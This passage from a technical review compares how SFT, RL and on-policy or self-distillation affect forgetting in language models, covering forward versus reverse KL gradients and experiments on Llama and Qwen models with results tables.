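| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
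| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that doesn't compare each answer with others to the same prompt, as GRPO does. Models often learned less from it than from GRPO, which makes its low forgetting less impressive in some cases. On Countdown, though, the Qwen model learned slightly more from REINFORCE than from SFT and lost none of its older abilities. GRPO also included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instructions. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data, not the penalty or the comparison between answers, protects older abilities.

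Some of the drops in performance after SFT are so large that they may not reflect lost knowledge. The larger Llama model's win rate on a test of general conversation fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after RL. The SFT model may have been answering ordinary requests in the format of a number puzzle.

#### Samples from the starting model

Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on correct answers that each model had written before training. This often caused severe forgetting too. On MMLU questions, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks when trained on its own answers and 28.9 when trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. Unfamiliar style or low likelihood can hardly explain forgetting caused by text the model wrote itself.

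Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the damage. On two Qwen models, this version of SFT had about the same accuracy as SFT on the larger model's answers, or better, and caused little or no forgetting. This agrees with the comparison of fresh and stale samples by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, and suggests that somewhat outdated data can be good enough. SFT on text saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

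The result for the starting model's own answers is hard to reconcile with the digit experiment, where the oracle labels were also the starting model's answers with the wrong ones removed, yet caused the least forgetting. The results probably differ because a few samples can represent a distribution over ten digits but not one over whole responses. Chen and colleagues drew five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones twice, which teaches the model to repeat those particular answers.

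KL was also a weaker predictor of forgetting in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. In the Llama-3.2-1B case above, training on the model's own answers caused a smaller KL shift (39.3 against 48.4) but more forgetting. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO on Countdown caused a KL shift of 34.9 and the model lost 0.9 points, while SFT on its own MMLU answers caused a shift of only 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points. KL values for different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but gaps like these are hard to reconcile with a general law linking KL to forgetting.

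### Why mode-seeking training might forget less

SFT minimises forward KL to the distribution behind the demonstrations. RL with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the starting model minimises reverse KL to an ideal policy $\pi^*$, which is the starting model reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and call reverse KL mode-seeking because it lets a model concentrate on one part of the target, as the concentrated student did in the earlier example. One might therefore expect SFT to keep old abilities better than RL.

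Chen and colleagues explain the opposite result with a simulation on a number line. The target has two peaks, a large one at −3 for old knowledge and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new task. When the model is a single bell curve that starts on the old peak, it forgets more under reverse KL than under forward KL, as usually expected. By the time its overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9, it has lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL.

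The result changes when the model has two bell curves, one near the old peak and a spare one at 0.5. Reverse KL moves the spare curve to the new peak and leaves the other almost unchanged. Forward KL first stretches the spare curve, then moves probability from the old peak to the new one, which reduces the overlap by 0.12. Chen and colleagues consider the two-curve case more realistic because a large language model has many modes. When they moved the new peak further away, the model began to forget under reverse KL too.

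The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of the KL direction. The forward-KL run that forgot used a learning rate of 0.15, while the reverse-KL run used 0.01. At 0.01, forward KL failed to learn the new peak, and the simulation didn't test any rate in between. The forward-KL samples also came only from the new peak, so nothing in the data preserved the old one, whereas the reverse-KL samples came from both of the model's curves.

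### Errors in unfamiliar contexts

A separate argument for on-policy data concerns the text the model predicts from, rather than likelihood or forgetting. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, called the prefix. When it generates text, it continues from a prefix it wrote itself. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe how an early error affects later predictions by putting the model in a context it never saw in training.

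In the percentage problem, good demonstrations start with "0.15" or "8". If the model starts with "95", no demonstration shows how to recover. Longer responses give the model more chances to make such a mistake. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares SFT to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

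This mismatch affects accuracy when the model generates text. It doesn't predict gradient spikes or forgetting, and making the demonstrations more likely wouldn't remove it, because even a demonstration with a perplexity of 1.2 contains no mistakes to recover from. In their survey of post-training, Zhao and colleagues likewise distinguish which prefixes a model reaches from which token it generates next. A method can change one without the other. For example, the student may write "95" itself, which makes the prefix on-policy, while the teacher's target for the next token is "wait", which the student would almost never write there.

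### On-policy distillation

Agarwal and colleagues proposed on-policy distillation to fix this mismatch, since the teacher then gives feedback on the student's own prefixes, including those that contain a mistake. Their general method has two independent settings, the share $\lambda$ of training text that the student writes and the measure $D$ of its distance from the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{dataset}}\left[D(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[D(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)\right]$$

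The method doesn't compute gradients through the sampling, which the researchers found keeps training stable. It also needs a student that can already write reasonable answers, so they used only students that had been through SFT.

The teacher was a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, an older kind of language model, and the students had 77 to 800 million parameters. On-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as standard distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. For summarisation and arithmetic, the on-policy version and one of the standard methods both used forward KL with the same teacher, so they differed in little except the source of the training text. The student's own text gave better results. The comparison measured the quality of the students' output, but not forgetting or training stability.

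Thinking Machines used a simpler version, which takes four steps:

1. The student writes several responses to each prompt, and the program records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads each response and computes its own probability for the same tokens.
3. Each token receives a reward of $\log \pi_T - \log \pi_S$, which is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does.
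4. An RL program updates the student with these rewards, treating each token separately from those that follow.

The rewards for the first token in the percentage problem would be as follows, using the spread-out student from the earlier comparison of forward and reverse KL:

| First token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0.15" | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
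| "8" | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| "95" | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |

The reward averages −0.78 over the student's samples, which is the negative of the reverse KL. The penalty falls on the token where the reasoning goes wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines, a wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from the earlier mistakes.

#### Computing cost

Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on 400,000 prompts, reaching 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. By extending the SFT curve, Thinking Machines estimated that SFT alone would need about two million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, distillation needed a ninth of the computation, or a thirtieth if generating the SFT answers is included.

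The SFT figure is an extrapolation, and both ratios leave out the first 400,000 prompts, which the two routes share. With those prompts included, the savings calculated from the post's numbers are about 3.4 times and 4.4 times. Qwen3's developers had already reported a saving over RL. From the same starting point, their model reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation and 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of RL.

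Much of on-policy distillation's advantage over RL comes from denser feedback. To show this, Thinking Machines trained a model with RL and then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. Both methods used text generated by the model being trained, so on-policy data can't explain the difference. The copy could also learn strategies from the teacher that the teacher had to discover during RL.

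#### Recovering lost chat behaviour

In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents. The model learned new facts but became worse at following instructions, as measured by IFEval. Thinking Machines then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher on general chat prompts.

| Model | Company knowledge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
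| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored nearly all of the lost ability without erasing the new knowledge. But the teacher was the original model, whose behaviour the company wanted back, so the result shows that distillation can repair the loss, but not that it can teach new material safely. The chat responses in the mixture also came from the original model, and no proportion of them fully preserved its IFEval score. LoRA didn't prevent the loss either.

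One test used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers to chat prompts, sampled at a temperature of 1.0. The model's IFEval score still fell at every practical learning rate. The model generated the training text itself, so the drop can't be due to text from another source or to text with unusually low likelihood under the model.

Thinking Machines attributes the decline to chance differences between each batch and the model's full distribution. The average gradient from fresh samples is zero, but any one batch gives a nonzero gradient, so each step moves the model slightly and the fixed answers are then no longer on-policy. In on-policy distillation, the reward for every token is exactly zero when student and teacher are identical, so this random movement doesn't occur. Part of the method's stability therefore comes from its loss rather than from the source of the text.

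#### Use in open-weight models

Several recent open-weight models use on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with SFT followed by GRPO. A single student then learns from all of them through on-policy distillation with reverse KL. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers in a similar way. Hugging Face finds that the developers all say they use on-policy distillation because a teacher gives feedback on every token, while an RL reward is one number for the whole attempt. Their stated reason does not include avoiding unlikely demonstrations, and DeepSeek's experts still start with ordinary SFT.

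### Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning

On-policy distillation needs a capable teacher, but developers often have only a set of demonstrations. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), in which the teacher is a copy of the student that is given the demonstration as input.

For each example, the student sees only the question and writes a response. The teacher sees the question and the demonstration, along with an instruction to answer in its own way. It then reads the student's response and gives a probability for every possible token at each position. The update moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Afterwards, the teacher's parameters $\phi$ move slightly towards the student's parameters $\theta$:

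$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\phi$$

They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.05. At 0.02, the teacher takes about 34 steps to incorporate half of a change in the student.

This averaging was essential. When the current student also served as the teacher, small random changes fed back into the targets and training diverged, even though all the text was on-policy. A frozen teacher was stable but gave worse results because it couldn't improve with the student. The theory behind SDFT uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice, so mode-seeking reverse KL isn't necessary for low forgetting when the student generates the text.

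The method relies on the model understanding the demonstrations it is given. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and 100% when given the matching one. Its responses with the demonstration also stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT.

The table shows the score on the new task, then the average on six older benchmarks. The "repair" row shows the Thinking Machines approach, which is SFT followed by on-policy distillation from the original model.

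| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with SDFT learned the most on every task and forgot almost nothing. Over half of SFT's forgetting after chemistry training was on IFEval, where the score fell from 74.3 to 35.3. When one model was trained on all three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills with SDFT but lost them with SFT as soon as the next task began.

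Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters from 2025. SDFT answered 89% of direct questions completely correctly and 98% of questions that drew on the facts indirectly. SFT scored 80% on both. The comparison isn't quite even, because SFT trained on questions and answers, while the SDFT teacher also had the source article. When the teacher had only the article, SDFT's score on direct questions fell to 75%.

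One experiment on the tool-use task used the same demonstration-reading teacher throughout. Students trained on text that the teacher had written in advance, either with SFT or by matching the teacher's full distributions. Both methods worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations, but neither matched SDFT. This supports training on the student's own prefixes, though only for accuracy on one new task.

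SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from the demonstration. It beat SFT by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion. It also had trouble with large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning for the first time. Student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" although they had been given no text.

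*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proposes a theory of why self-distillation causes less forgetting than SFT. It models reasoning as a path through a graph and shows that hints confine the student's updates to a few points on that path. SFT trains the student to follow the teacher's whole path, which drives the probability of older correct paths towards zero where they conflict with the new task.

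### What changes along with the data

Each of the main comparisons changes several things at once. Piskorz and colleagues later tried to vary them separately.

| Comparison | Source of the text | Training signal | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and GRPO, *RL's Razor* | Mostly larger models / current model | One correct token per position / one reward per response | 1–9×10⁻⁵ / 1–5×10⁻⁵ |
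| SFT and GRPO, *Retaining by Doing* | 70-billion-parameter model / current model | One correct token per position / one reward per response | Same for both, from 5×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ depending on the model |
| SFT and SDFT | Demonstrations / current model | One correct token per position / full teacher distribution | Same three options for both, from 5×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻⁵ |

Two methods with the same learning rate don't necessarily make equally large updates. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt, so a prompt contributes nothing to the reward gradient when its answers are all right or all wrong. As the model improves, it answers more prompts correctly every time, and those prompts stop contributing. SFT keeps training the model towards each demonstration's exact words even after the model can solve the problem. Some of RL's advantage may therefore come from making fewer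 effective updates.

The choice of settings can also exaggerate SFT's forgetting. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues selected each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone, which favours aggressive SFT runs over gentler ones that learn almost as much. Chen and colleagues compared two learning rates, a factor of ten apart, for SFT on the model's own answers. The lower rate reduced forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy even after ten epochs. *RL's Razor* has the broadest search, but its lowest SFT learning rate was 10⁻⁵. Joshi and colleagues have since used better-tuned SFT baselines to challenge such comparisons.

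The narrower experiments are more informative. Sampling new answers each epoch protected older abilities better than reusing the starting model's answers, even when the loss and the model generating the text were the same. Students also learned more from their own prefixes, both in the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues and in the test of SDFT with a fixed teacher. These results favour fresh, on-policy text, but none of the experiments varied only the likelihood of the demonstrations.

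## Experiments that vary the data source, the loss or the teacher alone

Comparisons of SFT and RL change several factors together. In September 2026, Piskorz and colleagues separated these factors in small models and found that on-policy text did little to prevent forgetting when they held the loss, the teacher and the learning rate fixed. A month later, in *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained all their distilled students on the students' own text and changed only the teacher. Some students forgot a good deal, while others forgot almost nothing.

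### Swapping the writer of the text

Distillation suits this kind of experiment because a teacher can score text from any model. Piskorz and colleagues could therefore change which model generated the training text and keep the rest of the training program the same. Their main students were Llama-3.2-1B models, which learned from Llama-3.1-8B teachers. They repeated the work with Qwen2.5 students of 1.5 billion parameters and teachers of 7 billion. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and three-number Countdown puzzles. They first trained a separate teacher for each task, then froze it. The Llama teachers solved 85.5% of the medical questions, 67.5% of the science questions and 99% of the puzzles.

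Each student trained for 150 steps, with 32 responses per step. Either the current student or the frozen teacher generated the responses. The loss was forward or reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, and the learning rate was 1×10⁻⁵ or 5×10⁻⁵. Each of the eight combinations was run with three seeds, for a total of 24 runs per task.

In this design, the student learns to match the teacher's distribution at every position, whether the student or the teacher wrote the preceding tokens, so changing the data source changes the contexts but not the target. In ordinary SFT, it also changes the tokens that the model must reproduce. The experiment therefore tests one part of the off-policy explanation, the idea that a model has to train on its own text to keep its abilities.

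### Learning rate and forgetting

Piskorz and colleagues measured forgetting by averaging scores on seven general benchmarks, which covered areas such as knowledge, coding, instruction following and social reasoning. They also counted the parameters that changed by less than a millionth, because earlier work had reported that on-policy training changes fewer parameters. The ranges below cover both writers and both KL directions for the Llama students.

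| | Learning rate 1×10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Changed by at most 1.3 points | Fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points |
| Parameters that barely moved | 85.3–89.6% | 51.9–60.0% |

The gap between the two columns is far larger than the spread within either, so the learning rate mattered much more than the writer. Most of the forgetting happened in the first 50 steps. At the higher rate, scores fell mainly on harder knowledge questions, coding, following instructions and emotional reasoning, and often rose slightly on tests of truthfulness and social bias.

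The Countdown experiments used six learning rates, from 1×10⁻⁵ to 6×10⁻⁵. General ability declined as the rate rose, whichever model wrote the training text. At equal rates, students that trained on the teacher's text forgot somewhat less than students that trained on their own in nearly every comparison, contrary to the off-policy explanation. With forward KL, the lowest rate gave top accuracy on the puzzles and no loss of general ability, so higher rates caused forgetting without improving accuracy.

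The learning rate may also explain the earlier finding about sparse updates. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) had compared public models before and after training and found that RL changed fewer parameters than SFT. Piskorz and colleagues looked up how developers had trained those models and found a median learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ for the SFT models and 5×10⁻⁷ for the models trained with RL or on preferences.

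Accuracy on the new tasks depended more on the KL direction than on whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. The best average over the three tasks was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% with either text and at either learning rate, while reverse KL scored between 35% and 72%.

Results on individual tasks varied more than these averages. The student generated text at a temperature of 1.0 and the teacher at 0.5, which may have skewed the comparison, so the researchers swapped the two temperatures on the medical questions. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap.

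| Loss and learning rate | Student's text | Teacher's text |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, 1×10⁻⁵ | 67.0 / 66.7 | 68.2 / 68.0 |
| Forward KL, 5×10⁻⁵ | 55.7 / 63.0 | 62.8 / 60.7 |
| Reverse KL, 1×10⁻⁵ | 69.3 / 67.5 | 5.7 / 27.0 |
| Reverse KL, 5×10⁻⁵ | 59.3 / 36.0 | 46.0 / 60.3 |

With forward KL at the lower learning rate, the results depended little on which model wrote the training text or on the sampling temperature. With reverse KL at the same rate, the student's own text gave the best result in the table and the teacher's text gave the worst. A score of 5.7% is far below chance on multiple-choice questions, so those students had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. Anyone who tested only reverse KL at this learning rate would have concluded that on-policy data is essential.

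### Why reverse KL depends on the writer

The gradients at the logits account for much of this difference. The earlier derivation of the SFT gradient carries over to forward KL, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the single correct token and $z_v$ for the student's logits:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{Forward KL}}{\partial z_v} = \pi_S(v) - \pi_T(v)$$

Like the SFT gradient, it always lies between −1 and 1. In reverse KL, the student's probabilities appear both as the weights of the average and inside the logarithm, and the product rule gives

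$$\frac{\partial\, \text{Reverse KL}}{\partial z_v} = \pi_S(v)\left[\log \frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - \text{Reverse KL}\right]$$

The logarithm has no upper limit, so the gradient can be large if the student often generates a token to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. The factor $\pi_S(v)$ in front of the logarithm shrinks the gradient towards zero for tokens that the student almost never generates, however much probability the teacher assigns them.

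Suppose only two tokens can begin the answer to the percentage problem. The table shows the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of one of them. Training makes that token less likely when the derivative is positive and more likely when it is negative.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "95", a mistake | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
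| "95", a mistake | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.50 | 3.45 |
| "8", a good opening | 0.001 | 0.5 | −0.499 | −0.007 |

In the last row, the teacher gives "8" a probability of one half. Forward KL pushes the student strongly toward that probability, while reverse KL barely does. Text from the teacher contains many contexts like this, where the student gives almost no probability to the teacher's preferred continuation, so reverse KL provides little training signal there. In contexts from the student's own text, reverse KL can at least suppress the student's mistakes.

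Piskorz and colleagues also prove that, under forward KL, a change in the distribution over responses changes the average gradient by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new distributions. The constant depends on how strongly the parameters can move the logits, not on how unlikely any token is. Reverse KL has no such guarantee. If one response in a hundred passes through the context in the table's second row, those responses add 0.005 to the average gradient at that logit under forward KL and 0.035 under reverse KL. The forward KL figure can't grow any further, but the reverse KL figure keeps rising as the teacher's probability falls.

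The reverse-KL gradient rises slowly, though. Cutting the teacher's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles it. The proof shows that reverse KL can be more sensitive to which model wrote the text, but it doesn't show that a particular run will fail or that student-written text must work better. The experimental setup may also have exaggerated the problem. The loss used the teacher's distribution at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds between any two tokens, so odds of a thousand to one against a token become a million to one. However, reverse KL was also the more fragile loss in a later mathematics experiment at a temperature of 1.0.

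Forward KL on the teacher's text, the combination that resembles SFT, has a bounded gradient at the logits. Reverse KL, which developers usually pair with on-policy data, can produce very large gradients. This contradicts the common intuition that training resembling SFT is the more dangerous of the two.

#### Gradient spikes and clipping

The measurements agree with this analysis. In the Countdown runs, reverse KL produced larger and more erratic gradients than forward KL, with sharp spikes early in training. Every recorded gradient in these runs exceeded the clipping limit, so clipping shrank all of them and might have hidden a difference between the two sources of text.

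When Piskorz and colleagues turned it off, reverse KL did much worse. Forward KL still worked at the higher learning rates, especially on the teacher's text. The learning rate still affected forgetting the most, although on-policy training with forward KL now led to particularly low general scores.

They suggest that the optimiser explains why spikes hurt the new task without causing more forgetting. A spike inflates the running average that Adam uses to rescale its steps, so the next corrections are too small, but the parameters also don't move far. On-policy training may be harmed more because the disrupted student also generates the next batch.

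### From teacher-like to student-like text

Comparing two writers gives only two points. Piskorz and colleagues also built a dial, $\lambda$, that mixes the predictions of student and teacher as they write:

$$\pi_\lambda(v) \propto \pi_S(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2} \times \pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}$$

The student alone generates the text at $\lambda = 1$, and the teacher alone does at $\lambda = -1$. Values outside this range exaggerate the difference between the two models, with a cap that stops the program from promoting tokens that are implausible under both models. Suppose the student opens with "0.15" 80% of the time and the teacher does so 20% of the time, and the only alternative is "8". Changing $\lambda$ then has the following effect.

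| Setting of $\lambda$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "0.15" | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

They trained Llama students on Countdown across this range. With forward KL, accuracy stayed above 80% at every setting and varied by only 5.2 points at the lower learning rate. With reverse KL at the lower rate, students did well on student-like text and badly on teacher-like text. At the higher rate, reverse KL was unstable throughout and some runs collapsed.

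Forgetting hardly changed as the text went from student-like to teacher-like. At the teacher-like extreme, the program chose tokens to which the student gave a lower probability than the teacher did, and the students still kept their general abilities at the lower learning rate. In a single-seed repetition with Qwen2.5-1.5B at the higher rate, student-like text caused more forgetting than teacher-like text. Unfamiliar contexts alone therefore did little damage. We can't tell from this experiment whether unfamiliar targets do damage, because the target was the teacher's distribution at every setting.

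#### A breakdown hidden by a low loss

Similar final scores can also follow very different training runs. When Llama students trained on their own text with forward KL, that text became largely incoherent for a while. Around steps 10 to 20, both models spread their probability almost evenly over the vocabulary at later positions in the response. The loss gave no warning of this, because forward KL is the difference between two quantities:

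$$\text{Forward KL} = -\sum_v \pi_T(v) \log \pi_S(v) - H(\pi_T)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, and $H(\pi_T)$ is the teacher's entropy. Both had risen to nearly 12, the level for a random guess among about 160,000 tokens, so the difference between them was small. The teacher could not usefully predict the next token when the preceding text was nonsense.

The students' early tokens improved first, which gave the teacher better context for correcting the tokens that followed. By step 50 the students averaged 37% on science questions and 56% on medical ones, and general ability had fallen by only 1.3 and 0.8 points, respectively. Part of the recovery depended on testing at a temperature of 0.5, since accuracy on a small science sample dropped sharply at 1.0. When the student trained on the teacher's text instead, its confidence rose steadily from the start, whereas on-policy training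 progressed less smoothly but reached a similar result.

### Where on-policy text helped

On-policy text did have a clear advantage on harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues took students trained on three-number Countdown puzzles and tested them on four-number puzzles without further training. At the lower learning rate, students trained on their own text scored 10 to 15% higher with either KL direction. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern. This fits the argument about errors in unfamiliar contexts, since a student is more likely to make a mistake on a harder puzzle and have to recover from it.

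The lead didn't reliably last through later RL. The researchers trained 24 students, one for each combination of writer, loss, learning rate and seed, on four-number puzzles with GRPO for 300 steps. The highest final rewards came from students that had learned from the teacher's text, either with forward KL at the lower learning rate or with reverse KL at the higher one, even though these students had started close to zero. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower rate improved quickly and then collapsed, including those that had trained on their own text. Every run used on-policy RL with the same settings, so the difference must have come from the students' earlier training. The rewards were measured on training problems, not on a test set.

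On-policy text also reduced how much the student copied the teacher's irrelevant habits, but only with reverse KL. A Qwen2.5 teacher with 3 billion parameters received a correct solution and an instruction to reason in Spanish, but the student received neither. Students in most conditions reasoned almost entirely in Spanish after training, including those trained on their own text with forward KL. The student trained on its own text with reverse KL mostly stayed in English. A teacher given an English sentence will usually continue it in English despite the instruction, and reverse KL lets the student match that continuation without adopting Spanish. The experiment had one run per condition.

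Longer answers might also favour on-policy text, because small differences between student and teacher build up over more tokens. The teachers' answers in the main Llama experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, so Piskorz and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 mathematics problems for which the teacher's solutions averaged 622 tokens. The untrained student scored 53.1% on MATH-500, and the best checkpoints in the various conditions scored between 53.3% and 59.0%. On-policy training with reverse KL at the lower learning rate scored highest. The researchers call this suggestive, since they ran each condition once and picked the best checkpoint by its score on MATH-500 itself. As before, the higher learning rate caused more forgetting. General ability stayed near 41.4% at the lower rate and fell to between 33.7% and 35.9% at the higher one.

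No student had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and no task needed solutions longer than about 2,000 tokens, while reasoning models often write ten times as much. The teachers came from the same model families as the students, so their text may have been closer to the students' own than human writing would be. The teachers also supplied a full distribution at each position, which is gentler than SFT on single tokens. On Countdown, the researchers also tried a version of forward KL whose target is a single token sampled from the teacher, which is close to SFT on the teacher's text, and the results followed the same pattern.

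### Changing the teacher while the student writes

*OPDArena* varies the target, which the dial left fixed. Xu and colleagues started from five Qwen base models, which had learned only from general text. They trained two copies of each on about 50,000 mathematics problems, one with SFT on written solutions and the other with GRPO. They then used each trained copy as the frozen teacher for a student, which was a fresh copy of the same base model. The students wrote their own responses and learned from them with reverse KL, at the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Other students learned from larger base models that had received no mathematics training.

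The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over two seeds. The mathematics score covers five competition-style tests, and the general score covers seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

| Training | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 51.37 |
| SFT | 47.32 | 48.54 |
| RL | 45.39 | 52.12 |
| On-policy distillation from the SFT model | 44.34 | 47.23 |
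| On-policy distillation from the RL model | 45.48 | 52.12 |
| On-policy distillation from Qwen3-14B-Base | 31.56 | 50.32 |

Both students that learned from a copy of themselves reached about the same mathematics score, but the one with the SFT-trained teacher lost 4.14 points of general ability, while the one with the RL-trained teacher gained 0.75. The student of the SFT-trained teacher lost more than its teacher had, although it trained only on its own text. The other models in the main results had smaller gaps in the same direction. Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.72 points with an SFT-trained teacher and 0.24 with an RL-trained one, while Qwen3-4B lost 2.15 with an SFT-trained teacher and gained 0.01 with an RL-trained one.

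The comparison between the two teachers is more confounded than the one between their students, because SFT ran at ten times the learning rate of RL and may have moved its model further for that reason alone. Whatever caused the difference between the teachers, the damage still passed to the student, even though the student trained on on-policy text at a low learning rate.

#### Change outside the trained subject

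Xu and colleagues wanted to know how much of each model's change spilled over from mathematics into other subjects. They measured the distance between the predictions of the original and trained models with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric relative of KL:

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

It is zero for identical distributions and never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. They averaged it over fixed text from the mathematics tests to get $D_{\text{in}}$, and over text from the general tests to get $D_{\text{OOD}}$ (OOD stands for out-of-domain). The ratio $\rho = D_{\text{OOD}} / D_{\text{in}}$ is the amount the model changed on general text per unit of change on mathematics text.

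| Training of Qwen3-8B | $D_{\text{in}}$ | $D_{\text{OOD}}$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0692 | 0.0295 | 0.43 |
| RL | 0.0346 | 0.0023 | 0.07 |
| Distillation from the SFT model | 0.0667 | 0.0257 | 0.39 |
| Distillation from the RL model | 0.0379 | 0.0028 | 0.07 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-14B-Base | 0.0055 | 0.0055 | 0.99 |

Each student closely resembled its teacher by this measure. The SFT model's student changed less than twice as much as the RL model's student in mathematics, but about nine times as much outside it.

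Across methods and checkpoints, change outside mathematics ($D_{\text{OOD}}$) tracked forgetting more consistently than change within it. This qualifies the rule in *RL's Razor*, which predicted forgetting from the KL shift on the new task. However, $D_{\text{OOD}}$ is measured on the same tests as forgetting, so it is more a description of where a model changed than a forecast of how much it will forget. The ratio $\rho$ also needs careful interpretation. Distillation from the 14-billion-parameter model has the highest $\rho$ in the table, mainly because the student learned almost no mathematics, and its general ability fell by about a point.

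#### What the student inherits

A more capable teacher can make forgetting worse. Qwen3-8B-Base had a higher general score than Qwen2.5-7B-Base (51.37 against 49.82) and was also better at mathematics. As a teacher, it nevertheless lowered the smaller model's general score to 47.13 and its mathematics score from 26.08 to 24.17. Xu and colleagues suspected that the student was spending its effort on imitating the larger model's general habits. To test this, they built a teacher that contained only what the larger model had learned from its mathematics training:

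$$q(v) \propto \pi_0(v) \times \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(v)}$$

$\pi_0$ is the small model before training, and the fraction is a token's probability in the large model after its mathematics training divided by its probability before. If that training tripled a token's probability in the large model, the new teacher triples the token's probability under $\pi_0$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The table shows the change in Qwen3-4B-Base, in percentage points, after 120 steps with each teacher.

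| Teacher | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +1.01 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | +1.87 | −1.92 |
| Only the changes from SFT | +1.99 | −0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B after RL | +12.49 | −0.23 |
| Only the changes from RL | +14.70 | −0.19 |

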